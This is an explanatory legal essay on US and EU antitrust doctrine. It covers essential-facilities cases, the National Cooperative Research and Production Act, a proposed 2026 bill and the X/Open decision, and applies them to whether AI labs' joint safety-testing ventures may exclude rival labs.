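| | Fourth lab kept out | Fourth lab admitted free |
|---|---|---|
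| Each founder's earnings if the tests work | $100 million | $70 million |
| Each founder's expected earnings | $50 million | $35 million |
| Do the founders invest $40 million each? | Yes | No |
| Consumers' gain if the tests exist and work | $60 million | $110 million |
| Consumers' expected gain, given the founders' decision | $30 million | Nothing |

Once the tests exist, opening the venture is worth $50 million to consumers. But founders who expect to have to open it never build the tests. If admitting the fourth lab instead cut each founder's earnings only to $85 million, each would expect to earn $42.5 million and would still invest, so exclusion would simply cost consumers an expected $25 million. A judge who reviews the venture after it has succeeded will struggle to tell which case applies.

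Under the rule that Chang and colleagues propose, a court would not have to find out. The rule follows the usual steps of the rule of reason, with two changes in the venture's favor. First, the venture needs only a plausible efficiency reason that the challenger can't show is a pretext. Second, at the balancing step, the court orders admission only if it would order a single company to share the same asset. The fourth lab would lose in both versions unless the tests were an essential facility.

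Balto would stop most cases even earlier. Under Balto's test, an excluded firm reaches a jury only if the venture has market power and the firm needs the facility to compete but cannot duplicate it, alone or with others. Balto thinks a rival network is probably feasible where the venture has less than half of the available demand. A fourth lab that could write its own decent tests within a reasonable time would lose without a trial. Businesses could easily predict that result, but in the second version consumers would pay higher prices unless the lab's own tests lowered prices as much as joining would have.

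Under Hovenkamp's approach, whether the founders must admit the latecomer depends on what the venture does. If it writes tests, they could turn the latecomer away, because writing tests is like developing the flash cube. He would look harder at exclusion from a system for reporting incidents, because such a system becomes more useful with every member, and exclusion from a dominant network can shut a firm out of much of its market. If the venture is dominant, he would also be suspicious of any rule that stopped the founders from developing tests outside it.

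Chang and colleagues count Carlton and Salop's rule among those that first require proof of harm to consumers. Salop's later checklist also roughly follows the rule of reason, but it compares the closed venture both with the same venture without the restriction and with no venture at all. In the first version of the example, the closed venture is better than no venture. In the second version, the restriction fails. Even in the first version, an entry fee of a little over $30 million, split among the founders, would make the investment worthwhile and give consumers the lower prices.

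Salop's approach gives the best answer if the court gets the numbers right, and the other three are partly ways to deal with the likely errors. The best evidence would probably be the plans the founders wrote before anyone knew whether the tests would work. If they approved the spending on the assumption that other labs would join, they could hardly claim later that they needed exclusivity. AI labs may also find the investment argument harder to make than Kodak would have, because they have reasons to pay for safety tests even if competitors get them too. A serious accident at any lab could bring lawsuits and regulation for all of them.

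## From Otter Tail to Trinko: the essential-facilities cases against single firms

In 1997, Chang and colleagues proposed that courts order a joint venture to admit a rival only if they would make a single company share the same asset. At the time, this test would have left excluded firms some hope, because courts had begun in the 1970s to extend the duty to share that *Terminal Railroad* imposed on a group to single firms. The Supreme Court has since narrowed that duty so much that a single firm almost never has to help a rival. But in the opinion that narrowed it most, the Court also explained why groups are different.

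### Power lines and a football stadium

Otter Tail Power Company supplied electricity to homes and businesses in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. Each town generally had room for only one distribution system, so companies and towns competed to run it when a franchise expired. Elbow Lake, Minnesota, and Hankinson, North Dakota, voted to run their own systems, but they needed power from outside, and Otter Tail owned the only available transmission lines. The company refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry power from other suppliers that were willing to sell. Elbow Lake built a generating plant, while Hankinson gave up its plan and renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

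In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Otter Tail, an electric utility, had violated section 2 of the Sherman Act by using its monopoly power to shut out competition from town-owned systems. Otter Tail argued that otherwise more towns would drop its service and its business would decline. The Court answered that under the Act, a firm should protect itself with better service and lower costs.

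The justices disagreed mainly about regulation. The Federal Power Commission could order power companies to connect with one another, but Congress had considered and dropped a general duty to carry power for anyone who asked. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in part, thought Congress had meant to leave refusals to the Commission. The majority thought Congress had wanted companies to make voluntary deals, which antitrust law governs like any others. The case also involved more than a refusal to deal, because Otter Tail had signed contracts that barred the use of its lines to supply breakaway towns and had sponsored lawsuits to delay those towns.

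The D.C. Circuit stated a much more general principle in *Hecht v. Pro-Football, Inc.* (1977). In 1965 a group of promoters wanted to bring a second professional football team to Washington. They said RFK Stadium was the only suitable place to play, but the Redskins' lease barred any other professional football team from renting it until 1990. The league would not seriously consider the promoters until they had a stadium, and the Redskins would not seriously negotiate over the stadium until the promoters had a team.

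The promoters lost at trial, but the appeals court ordered a new one, partly because the judge had refused to instruct the jury on essential facilities. The court said that the holders of a facility that would-be competitors can't practicably duplicate must share it "on fair terms." The facility need not be indispensable, as long as duplicating it would be uneconomic and lacking access would severely handicap those competitors. The holders may refuse if sharing is impractical or would keep them from serving their own customers properly.

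This resembles Black's reasoning in *Associated Press*, but the duplication requirement makes it stricter. AP might well have avoided liability under it, since two competitors had built large news services.

The court in *Hecht* ruled on an agreement, the lease, although lawyers often group the case with the single-firm cases. It said only in a footnote that the doctrine would also support a monopolization claim. A lab that paid an independent testing company not to test a rival's models would be in much the same position as the Redskins and could not claim to have acted alone.

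### The four elements of the MCI test

The best-known test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). MCI carried long-distance traffic between cities by microwave. To reach its customers' telephones, it had to connect its equipment to the local networks of AT&T, which also sold long-distance service. AT&T refused the connections that MCI needed for two services that used switching machines. The court drew on *Terminal Railroad*, *Otter Tail* and *Hecht* to list what a plaintiff must prove:

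1. **A monopolist controls the essential facility.** AT&T had complete control of the local lines.
2. **A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.** MCI would have had to lay millions of miles of cable to individual homes and businesses, and regulators would not have authorized anything so wasteful.
3. **The monopolist denies the competitor use of it.** AT&T did not dispute this. It had made some connections under a court order in 1973 but dismantled them as soon as an appeals court lifted the order.
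4. **The monopolist could feasibly provide it.** AT&T showed no legitimate technical or business reason for refusing. An owner that lacked space, or faced an applicant in poor financial health, might have one.

The second element usually matters most, because the test doesn't separately define "essential." The court was concerned that a monopolist could use its control of one stage of production to monopolize the next.

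AT&T mainly argued that it had honestly read a 1971 decision by the telephone regulator as not requiring these connections. The jury was entitled to disbelieve this, partly because AT&T's staff had written in internal documents of "buying time" through "delaying tactics." A lab that gave security as its reason for not sharing safety tests could expect a plaintiff to look for similar documents.

### The joint ski ticket at Aspen

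Two years later, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a single firm for refusing to cooperate with a rival, but on different grounds. Aspen, Colorado, had four ski mountains, and environmental and planning rules made it hard to open another. One company owned three and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company repeatedly demanded a bigger share of the proceeds, then canceled the ticket. Highlands tried to recreate it and in effect offered to buy the larger company's lift tickets at full retail price, but the larger company refused.

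In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict for Highlands. Aspen Skiing had refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full price, and the jury could infer that it gave up that money because it expected to gain more later by weakening a competitor. The appeals court had also relied on the essential-facilities doctrine, but the Supreme Court did not. Under the *MCI* test for that doctrine, Highlands would have had to prove that it needed the joint ticket to compete. The Supreme Court focused more on why Aspen Skiing had given up profitable sales.

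Under this reasoning, a monopolist that cooperated with a rival and then stopped faces more legal risk than one that never cooperated. For example, a dominant lab would be at greater risk of liability if it sold safety tests to a rival for years and then refused to sell them even at its usual price than if it had never sold them.

### Trinko's three reasons

In 1996 Congress required local telephone companies to share parts of their networks with new competitors. Verizon, the local company in New York, left many competitors' orders unfilled in late 1999, and regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then sued under section 2. The firm alleged that Verizon was neglecting competitors' orders so as to discourage customers from switching.

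The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), ruled for Verizon. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, gave three reasons why courts should rarely make a firm share with its rivals:

1. Forced sharing discourages investment. A firm has less reason to build something valuable if it will have to share it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own.
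2. Courts would have to set the price, quantity and other terms, which judges are badly placed to do.
3. Making competitors negotiate with one another may help them collude, which Scalia called "the supreme evil of antitrust."

The other three justices would have dismissed the case because AT&T, and not its customer, was the proper party to sue.

Scalia placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 and distinguished Verizon's case from it. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its failures to give rivals access did not suggest that it was sacrificing profits. Refusing to sell at a regulated price based on cost is also much weaker evidence of a firm's motives than refusing to sell at its own retail price. And the ski company already sold lift tickets to the public, while Verizon had to build new systems to give rivals access to parts of its network. *Otter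 Tail* also differed from Verizon's case because the power company already carried electricity for other customers.

Scalia wrote that the Court had never recognized the essential-facilities doctrine and saw "no need either to recognize it or to repudiate it," so lower courts may still use it. Recognizing it would not have helped the law firm, because the doctrine applies only when a rival has no access, and the 1996 law already provided access.

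Regulation counted in Verizon's favor, although the Federal Power Commission's power to order connections had not protected Otter Tail from antitrust liability. The difference seems to be that Congress had given the Commission limited authority, while the telephone regulators enforced detailed sharing duties and had already punished Verizon for breaking them. AI labs have no similar duty to share safety tests, so a lab could not easily use this part of *Trinko* in its defense.

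### Price squeezes

A rival can also complain of a price squeeze, in which a firm deals with it but at a price that makes competing impossible. Suppose a telephone company charges independent internet providers $30 a month for a line and its own customers $32 a month for internet service. A provider with $5 of other costs per customer loses $3 a month on each one if it matches the $32 price.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009) mostly ended price-squeeze claims. If antitrust law doesn't require a firm to sell to a rival, the rival can't sue just because the gap between the firm's wholesale and retail prices is too small. The telephone company did have to sell to linkLine, but Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Holds Price Squeezes Generally Cannot Be Challenged* explains that this duty came from telephone regulations, not antitrust law.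 The rival must prove either an antitrust duty to deal or predatory retail prices, and can't win by combining two claims that fail separately.

A group has less freedom than a single firm to set prices, because under *Northwest* it may still be illegal per se for the group to sell to a rival on much worse terms. A single lab could usually offer its rivals test reports at a ruinous price without antitrust liability.

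### The single-firm rule in 2026

The essential-facilities doctrine survives in some lower courts, but it is hard to use. In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on January 8, 2026, the medical-technology company AliveCor had built software that used heart-rate data from the Apple Watch to detect an irregular heartbeat. Apple changed the algorithm behind the data and stopped sharing the old version. AliveCor could not get its software to work with the new data and discontinued the software. Around the same time, Apple released its own heart-rhythm feature.

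Apple did not dispute that it had monopoly power over heart-rhythm apps on the Watch, but AliveCor still lost without a trial. The court treated *Aspen Skiing* and essential facilities as two separate exceptions to the rule that firms need not deal with rivals. AliveCor did not rely on *Aspen Skiing*, and it could not show that the old data was essential, because Apple's own feature used other data, which Apple shared with developers. AliveCor objected that this other data would support only an inferior product, but the court said the doctrine doesn't entitle a rival to whatever would help it compete best.

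Being the only supplier of an ingredient did not create a duty to deal either. *Antitrust Antidote* (Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, 2026) describes a February ruling about a plant-based fat substitute. The makers of David protein bars bought its sole producer, which then stopped selling to other food companies. A federal court in New York dismissed those companies' claims because they had not shown harm to competition in any properly defined market, or even that their products competed with David's for the same customers.

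Plaintiffs may do better if they challenge a refusal as part of a wider campaign. In 2024, a federal appeals court allowed such a case against Duke Energy, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on January 12, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the ruling, says in its summary, *Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC v. NTE Carolinas II, LLC*, that a firm could now be liable for the combined effect of individually lawful acts. Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) cites *linkLine* as authority against combining claims in this way.

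Two other petitions in early 2026 also ended without a decision on the duty to deal. The property-data company CoStar asked whether a claim that *Trinko* forbids can go ahead "if the plaintiff calls it something else," in the words of SCOTUSblog's *CoStar Group, Inc. v. Commercial Real Estate Exchange, Inc*. The Court denied the petition in March. Google asked when a judge may order a firm to deal with competitors as a remedy for other violations, according to SCOTUSblog's *Google LLC v. Epic Games, Inc*, but that case settled.

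### Is the duty too narrow?

The main arguments appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*, a report on single-firm conduct that the Department withdrew in May 2009. The report concluded that liability for simply refusing to deal with a rival should play no meaningful part in enforcing section 2. Several experts who spoke at the hearings held for the report disagreed. Some warned that giving monopolists complete freedom to refuse would let harmful refusals go unpunished, or would lead legislatures to regulate one industry after another. Some thought judges exaggerate how hard it is to set a price, because a court can often look at what the firm charges other customers.

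One expert suggested setting a price for access that would protect the monopolist's profits. Suppose the monopolist earns $10 on each customer. If a rival offers to cover the cost of supplying it and pay more than $10 for each customer who switches, the monopolist is better off accepting. A court could then order the deal without reducing the reward for building the facility. The rival could afford this only if it were more efficient or had a better product, so the rule would help customers without keeping weak competitors in business. But a court would have to work out the profit per customer, and prices might not fall much.

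The Department replied that courts have no good way to tell whether an offer is fair, especially as costs and demand change. It also worried that a firm would hesitate to start cooperating if it might never be able to stop.

Wong-Ervin and colleagues think the duty is still too broad. They call the Ninth Circuit's separate exception for essential facilities "troubling" because determined rivals usually find a way around a missing input, especially when the input is data. They also quote the economist Dennis Carlton, who had written with Salop about access to joint ventures. Carlton argues that two firms already have a private incentive to cooperate when it is efficient, so a court can only make things worse by forcing them to.

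Carlton's argument leaves out the possibility that a monopolist may gain more from weakening a rival than from a profitable deal with it, as the jury could infer in *Aspen Skiing*. AliveCor tried to work around the missing data and failed. The critics therefore seem right that some refusals harm customers and go unpunished. The reply to them is stronger on remedies, because a court would have had to decide how long Apple must keep running an outdated algorithm for a competitor's benefit, and at what price.

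### Does admission to a group avoid the pricing problem?

The law firm in *Trinko* also relied on *Terminal Railroad* and *Associated Press*. Scalia answered in a footnote that those cases involved concerted action, which raises greater concern about competition. He added that courts could remedy concerted action by ordering "nondiscriminatory admission to the club," without estimating what a free market would have produced.

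The footnote would help an excluded lab, because a venture could not simply repeat *Trinko*'s warnings about forced sharing. But Scalia was only explaining why two old cases did not help a customer of a single firm. He did not say when a group must admit anyone, and the footnote does not lower the threshold that *Northwest* set for per se treatment.

*Trinko*'s three reasons also apply unevenly to groups. The risk of collusion is a weaker objection to admitting rivals when the members already negotiate with one another, though a venture that admits every rival has no outside competitors. The concern about investment is nearly as strong for a group as for a single firm, as Hovenkamp's flash-cube example shows, and the footnote doesn't address that concern.

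The claim about price is partly right. Suppose three labs spent $30 million writing safety tests and now spend $12 million a year running them. If a fourth lab adds nothing to the running costs, the annual charge is easy to set at $3 million each. The buy-in fee is much harder to set. An equal share of the original cost would be $7.5 million. The founders might argue that the tests had only an even chance of working, so a fair share is $15 million. The newcomer might answer that half the tests are out of date and offer $3.75 million. A rule against discrimination can't settle this, because none of the founders joined late and paid a fee that could serve as a comparison.

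The same difficulty arose in the two cases in the footnote. Neither order set an entry price, and the St. Louis railroads were still fighting over charges in the 1920s. The St. Louis order also went beyond admitting new owners, because it let railroads use the terminals without becoming owners.

The price can also be easy to find in a case against a single firm. In *Aspen Skiing*, it was the price of a lift ticket. In *United States v. Otter Tail Power Co.* (D. Minn. 1971), the decree required service only at "compensatory" rates and on terms subject to the Power Commission's approval, so the judge did not have to calculate a rate. A court needs either an existing price to copy or a regulator to set one. A group often has an existing price, the one its members pay, but a new safety research venture might not. Its members might contribute researchers, computing power and access to their models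 instead of cash. An outside lab that wanted only to buy a test report would then be asking for something the members had never bought.

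## US law and policy on who may join a research venture

Most of the ventures in the cases so far were already running when a rival asked to join. Joint research is different because nobody knows at the start whether it will produce anything worth sharing. The Justice Department and Congress have addressed joint research directly since the 1980s. Neither has required research ventures to admit everyone who applies, but officials in both have accepted that a venture may have to admit rivals that could not do the research without it.

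### The Justice Department's 1980 guide

In 1980 the Department published its *Antitrust Guide Concerning Research Joint Ventures* to reduce uncertainty about what companies could do together. *Antitrust Law*, a chapter of a biotechnology study by the Office of Technology Assessment (1984), lists the three dangers the Department identified. A venture might reduce competition among its members, its agreements might contain restrictions that harmed competition, or its limits on who could take part or use the results might create or abuse market power. The third danger covers a company that wants only the results as well as one that wants to join. But it is tied to market power, so a small venture could turn away either.

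Wright (1986) writes in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* that, under the guide, a venture's legality depended on the kind of research, the companies involved, their industry and any restrictions they accepted. Basic research in an industry with many competitors was the safest. The leading AI labs would have less assurance, because they are few and compete directly.

The Department wrote the guide soon after a court had closely examined joint research in *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979), a real case resembling Hovenkamp's flash-cube example. In 1967 Sylvania brought Kodak a camera flash that needed no battery. Kodak agreed to develop it jointly if Sylvania told no other camera maker about it, and later demanded the same secrecy from General Electric for another flash. Berkey, a competitor of Kodak, complained that the secrecy kept other companies from preparing cameras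 to work with the new flashes. A jury found the secrecy agreements unreasonable, and the Second Circuit thought the evidence could support that finding. The court said the claim that secrecy promoted innovation had "a hollow ring," because General Electric had kept a desirable product off the market for two years to suit Kodak.

The court refused to make Kodak give its competitors advance notice of its inventions. It was more suspicious of several firms agreeing to keep the rewards of innovation to themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that the court recognized that large companies might do research together on a scale the rest of their industry could not match, and might gain a decisive and unjustified advantage if they refused to let the others join. This remark helps an excluded lab, but Berkey complained about secrecy, not membership. Wright takes the case to mean that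 a venture with market power may have to disclose its results if outsiders need them to compete and can't easily duplicate them.

### Too many members or too few

Officials also worried about ventures that admitted everyone. Baxter (1983) explained why in *Antitrust Law and the Stimulation of Technological Invention and Innovation*, written while he ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Companies that research separately race to be first, because the winner may get a patent and the losers may fall behind. If they all belong to one venture, each shares in whatever it discovers, and none falls behind if it discovers nothing. The industry also depends on one group's judgment about which ideas to pursue, so a mistake does more harm.

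The Department had already sued the major car manufacturers over a joint program to develop pollution controls. It alleged that they had a reason to go slowly, since the program had no deadline and success would raise their costs without increasing sales. The manufacturers settled in 1969 and accepted an order not to conspire to delay the devices. Labs could also be tempted to go slowly on a strict safety test if it would be expensive or delay their models. A lab outside the venture that wanted to advertise safer models would have a reason to write tougher tests.

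Congress considered both problems when it passed the first version of the NCRPA in 1984. House and Senate negotiators explained the final text in a conference report, which Wright describes. They named four ways a research venture could harm competition: it could include too many competitors, exclude competitors, slow innovation, or lead its members to coordinate prices and other business decisions. The negotiators thought a venture was unlikely to have too many members if there was room for four or five other ventures of the same size. Baxter had testified that a venture with 15 to 20% of the relevant research was unlikely to do harm. The two thresholds are close, since five or six equal ventures would have about 17 to 20% each.

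Baxter also told the Senate that a venture might have to admit rivals if its research is efficient only when companies with 51% of the market work together. Once those companies have joined, the companies with the other 49% can't form an efficient venture of their own. The conference report also accepted that a venture might sometimes need to include every competitor in a market.

Baxter's two concerns are compatible. Excluding outsiders who can do the research themselves may leave the industry with a second research team, while excluding those who can't only puts them at a disadvantage. This supports Hovenkamp's distinction between writing tests and sharing incident reports, because an outsider may be able to write its own tests but can't discover on its own what went wrong inside other labs.

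A court would also have to decide who counts as a competitor in research. Under the conference report, competitors include any firm with the ability and incentive to do comparable work, alone or with others, and courts should consider foreign firms. Wright would also consider universities, nonprofit foundations and government laboratories. A group of leading labs might therefore have a much smaller share of safety research than of sales of advanced models. The Justice Department planned to measure shares by research spending, adjusted for each firm's ability to do the work. That adjustment could matter a lot in AI because outside researchers usually can't study a lab's unreleased models.

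### What the NCRPA protects

The House and Senate passed their 1984 bills unanimously, largely because members feared that American companies were losing ground to foreign competitors. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to organizations that write technical standards in 2004. The current text of the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* covers experiments, the systematic study of facts, and the collection, exchange and analysis of research information, which would include most of what a safety research venture is likely to do. It also lets members run a venture on a "protected and proprietary basis," so Congress plainly expected some ventures to keep their results private.

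The Act helps a venture in three ways:

1. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. This applies whether or not it has notified the government.
2. If the venture has notified the government, a plaintiff that wins can recover only its actual damages, plus interest and legal costs.
3. A plaintiff that brings a frivolous suit or acts in bad faith may have to pay the venture's legal costs.

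An excluded lab that proves it lost $20 million would ordinarily recover $60 million, but against a notified venture it would get $20 million plus interest and costs. It could still ask for an injunction against the membership rule.

The guarantee of rule-of-reason review could matter more than the limit on damages. If the NCRPA covered the venture, an excluded firm that met the *Northwest* threshold would still have to prove its case under the rule of reason, however powerful the group was. The Act does not mention refusals to admit, but choosing members seems to be part of "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture."

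Congress excluded several kinds of agreement from this protection. Members generally can't use the Act to defend an agreement about what they sell outside the venture. Nor can they use it to defend limits on sharing inventions they developed separately, or on doing other research, unless the limits are reasonably necessary to stop someone from misappropriating the venture's results or a member's confidential information. If labs that also sell cloud computing agreed not to serve a lab outside the venture, the Act would almost certainly not protect them. The same is true of an agreement to hold back models that failed the venture's tests. Ordinary antitrust law would apply to both agreements, including the per se rule where it fits.

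To get the limit on damages, a venture must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of its written agreement, naming its members and describing its nature and objectives. The agencies publish a short notice, which does not mean they approve of the venture. The venture must also notify them of each change in membership within 90 days. According to the conference report, failing to report a new member ends the limit for all members.

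Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this procedure rarely suits AI safety work, because researchers need to share findings quickly and without formal contracts. That objection is reasonable for two researchers who have found the same flaw in their models, but it matters less for a permanent venture with written rules, which is the kind a rival would most likely sue to join.

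### Openness and foreign members

The NCRPA does not regulate whom a research venture admits. Wright's 1986 article discussed amendments that would limit the size of protected ventures or how much they could restrict the distribution of their results, but the current Act contains no such limits.

Congress did require openness from organizations that develop voluntary standards. To qualify for protection, an organization must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and an appeals process, and it must make decisions by consensus. The limit on damages protects the organization itself, but a company that takes part directly in an unlawful standards activity, and whose business is likely to benefit from it, remains liable for treble damages.

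AI labs in a closed research venture could limit their liability to actual damages, while the same labs could face treble damages for helping to write a standard in an open organization. This difference makes some sense, because people outside an organization often rely on its standards, and *Allied Tube* shows that a company can manipulate an open vote. But it also gives labs a reason to describe their work as research. If customers or regulators started to treat the venture's tests as a standard, an excluded lab could argue that the work no longer counts as research.

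For research, the Act sets no conditions on members' nationality. If a venture produces a product, process or service, the limit on damages covers that production only if two conditions hold:

- The main production facilities are in the United States or its territories.
- Whoever controls each member is American, or comes from a country whose antitrust law treats American participants in joint production ventures no worse than its own.

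If a single member failed the second condition, the whole venture would lose its limit on damages for production. A venture that only did research could admit a French or Chinese lab without this problem. If it sold test reports, however, a court might decide that it was producing a service, so the members would have to check the law in each foreign member's home country. They would have a financial reason to be wary of some foreign applicants. But the Act does not require them to refuse foreign applicants, and it does not excuse a refusal that would otherwise be unlawful.

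### The 2000 guidelines and their missing replacement

In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission and the U.S. Department of Justice issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which covered joint projects of every kind. The guidelines described two safety zones in which the agencies would ordinarily not sue. One was for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. The other was for research collaborations when at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do closely competing work.

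A venture in a safety zone had no assurance that it could turn a competitor away. The agencies said that the guidelines did not cover the harm a collaboration might do to competition from rivals outside it, but that the agencies might still sue over such harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. According to Just Security, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others urged them to include guidance on AI security. Just Security describes the need mainly as clarity about what companies may share. By the summer of 2026 the agencies had issued no guidance on the subject. Clear guidance on sharing would help labs that already work together, but it would not settle whether they must admit an outsider.

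The agencies did something similar for cybersecurity in 2014, when they said antitrust law should not block legitimate information sharing. Congress still passed a law the next year, because a statement by federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs or prevent claims under state law. This limit matters especially in membership disputes, where the most likely plaintiff is the company the venture turned away.

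### The bill of July 2026

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026. The authors of the Just Security article, whose Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors and supports the bill, say that it would protect companies that share information or help one another with six kinds of risk:

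1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran turning AI into a weapon or stealing it, in a way that seriously threatens national security. This includes distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities.
2. AI helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. Certain serious risks to critical infrastructure.
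4. A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off.
5. AI improving itself in a way that creates one of these dangers.
6. Weak security that lets intruders in, if this creates one of these dangers or one of the four countries directs the intrusion.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay developing or releasing a model to address these risks. Such an agreement is much riskier under current law because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output.

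If sued, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk to get the protection. They would also need internal controls on using what they learned for other purposes, and would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. The Department could seek an injunction against conduct that violated antitrust law. A court could stop even a good-faith effort if it was reasonably likely to make the risks worse.

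Just Security's account of these safeguards includes no duty to admit other developers. Small and large companies could both use the protection, but that would not entitle a small company to join an existing group. The bill also would not clearly protect a group that excluded one, because it covers sharing, helping and coordinated delay, but not refusing to share. Labs that wanted to weaken a competitor would also fail the requirement to act only against a covered risk. A group would have a better argument for excluding a lab controlled from China, because withholding information from it might be part of preventing theft.

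Companies that coordinate a delay of their models would want every developer with a comparable model to join, because excluding one would often defeat the purpose. Just Security points out that if several American companies have comparable models, a Chinese lab needs access to only one of them for distillation. Companies would have more reason to exclude competitors from a venture whose tests helped its members win customers.

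### Should labs get an exemption?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have asked the government for years to remove antitrust obstacles to cooperation on security. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for large AI developers, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that cautious company lawyers would block most cooperation between ordinary employees unless the government offered guidance or a legal safe harbor.

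This is good evidence that the law makes companies cautious, but weaker evidence that it forbids what they want to do. Much of it comes from groups that want the law changed. Just Security itself says that some sharing of information about AI risks is presumably already legal, and that competition and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked together on safety in 2026 without an exemption. But coordinated delays carry a more serious legal risk, which guidance alone could not remove.

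The administration and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson distrusted the companies' motives for seeking a wider exemption, and antitrust experts had other objections. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of them whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standards organization might be able to deal with safety under existing law.

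One panelist objected to letting agencies or courts weigh safety benefits against lost competition. The panelist cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a reason for engineers to ban competitive bidding. This supports the companies' claim that a sincere safety purpose may not protect them in court. The panelist still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change guidance more easily as the technology develops. Several panelists suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months. That is too slow for an urgent security problem, but a new venture could probably wait that long for advice on its membership rule.

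The debate has mostly been about what labs may do together, with little attention to whom they may exclude. Congress could address both by protecting only ventures that meet membership conditions, as it did for standards organizations. Fully open membership would be hard to justify for a group that shares ways to bypass models' safeguards. Such a group could more easily meet a requirement to publish its admission criteria and give rejected applicants reasons.

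## European cases on closed industry groups

A safety research venture could comply with American law and still break European Union competition law, which covers agreements that restrict competition in the EU wherever the companies have their headquarters. In *Morgan Stanley / Visa International and Visa Europe* (2007), the European Commission fined a Delaware corporation and its European affiliate for keeping the British subsidiary of an American bank out of their card network. Labs that sell models in the EU would be in a similar position if they agreed in California to keep a rival out of their safety tests.

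Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. (Older decisions call it Article 85 or 81.) Firms can defend a restrictive agreement if they prove that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
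3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, whether one firm holds it or several hold it together. The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces both articles. Until 2004, companies could ask it to exempt an agreement in advance. Now they must judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for exemption, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

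### X/Open: a closed group that published its work

In the early 1980s, a business that switched to another make of computer often had to replace or rewrite its software, because most operating systems ran only on particular machines and most programs ran only on one operating system. AT&T's Unix could run on many kinds of machine, but it came in 30 to 35 commercial versions, and a program written for one had to be changed to run on another.

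Dossiers Brevets' *X/Open Group* (1987) reprints the Commission's 1986 decision on a group of nine computer makers, including Siemens, Olivetti and Digital. The group planned to choose a common set of existing interfaces, the rules by which programs and operating systems work together, and publish them in a guide that anyone could buy. Members did not have to follow the guide in their own products.

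The group mainly wanted large manufacturers in the European industry with Unix experience. The members said they expected an applicant to have more than $500 million in revenue from information technology, though they could accept a smaller company with special qualifications. Every applicant needed a majority vote, so the members could turn away a competitor that met all the criteria.

The Commission found that these admission rules could restrict competition. Outsiders had no influence on the choice of interfaces, and members would learn the result first. The Commission distinguished this advantage from the head start that companies normally hope to gain from joint research. Competitors of a research venture can develop their own product, but a company that wanted to follow the X/Open standard had to wait for the members to publish it. An outside AI lab would depend on a safety venture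 in the same way if customers insisted on the venture's tests.

The Commission still exempted the group until November 1990. It expected a common standard to encourage companies to write more software and to let users mix equipment from different suppliers. It also accepted that the group had to limit its membership, because only large manufacturers could normally be expected to contribute enough resources and a group that had to admit everyone might never agree on anything. It thought the members could best judge whether a newcomer would help or hinder the work, so they needed some discretion. The Commission trusted competitors to vote on new members much more than Hand did in the Associated Press case.

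The Commission called the group's willingness to publish its results as quickly as possible an essential element in the decision. Early publication shortened the members' head start, which reduced the harm from keeping others out. It also increased the benefits, because outside manufacturers and software companies could start making compatible products sooner. The group also had to report every rejected membership application to the Commission once a year, because the group might apply reasonable criteria unreasonably.

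The benefits came more slowly than the group suggested. At a demonstration the Commission hosted in Luxembourg, the computers ran modified software only after much work behind the scenes, according to Tech Monitor's *X/Open portability demonstration wins EEC support despite non conformance of code*.

A small group of labs that wrote common safety tests and published them promptly could make good use of this decision. But tests are harder to publish than interfaces, because a good score no longer means much if developers can train their models on the questions. The labs could publish their methods and keep the questions secret, but outsiders would then need the venture to run the tests for them.

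### SWIFT: a network with no substitute

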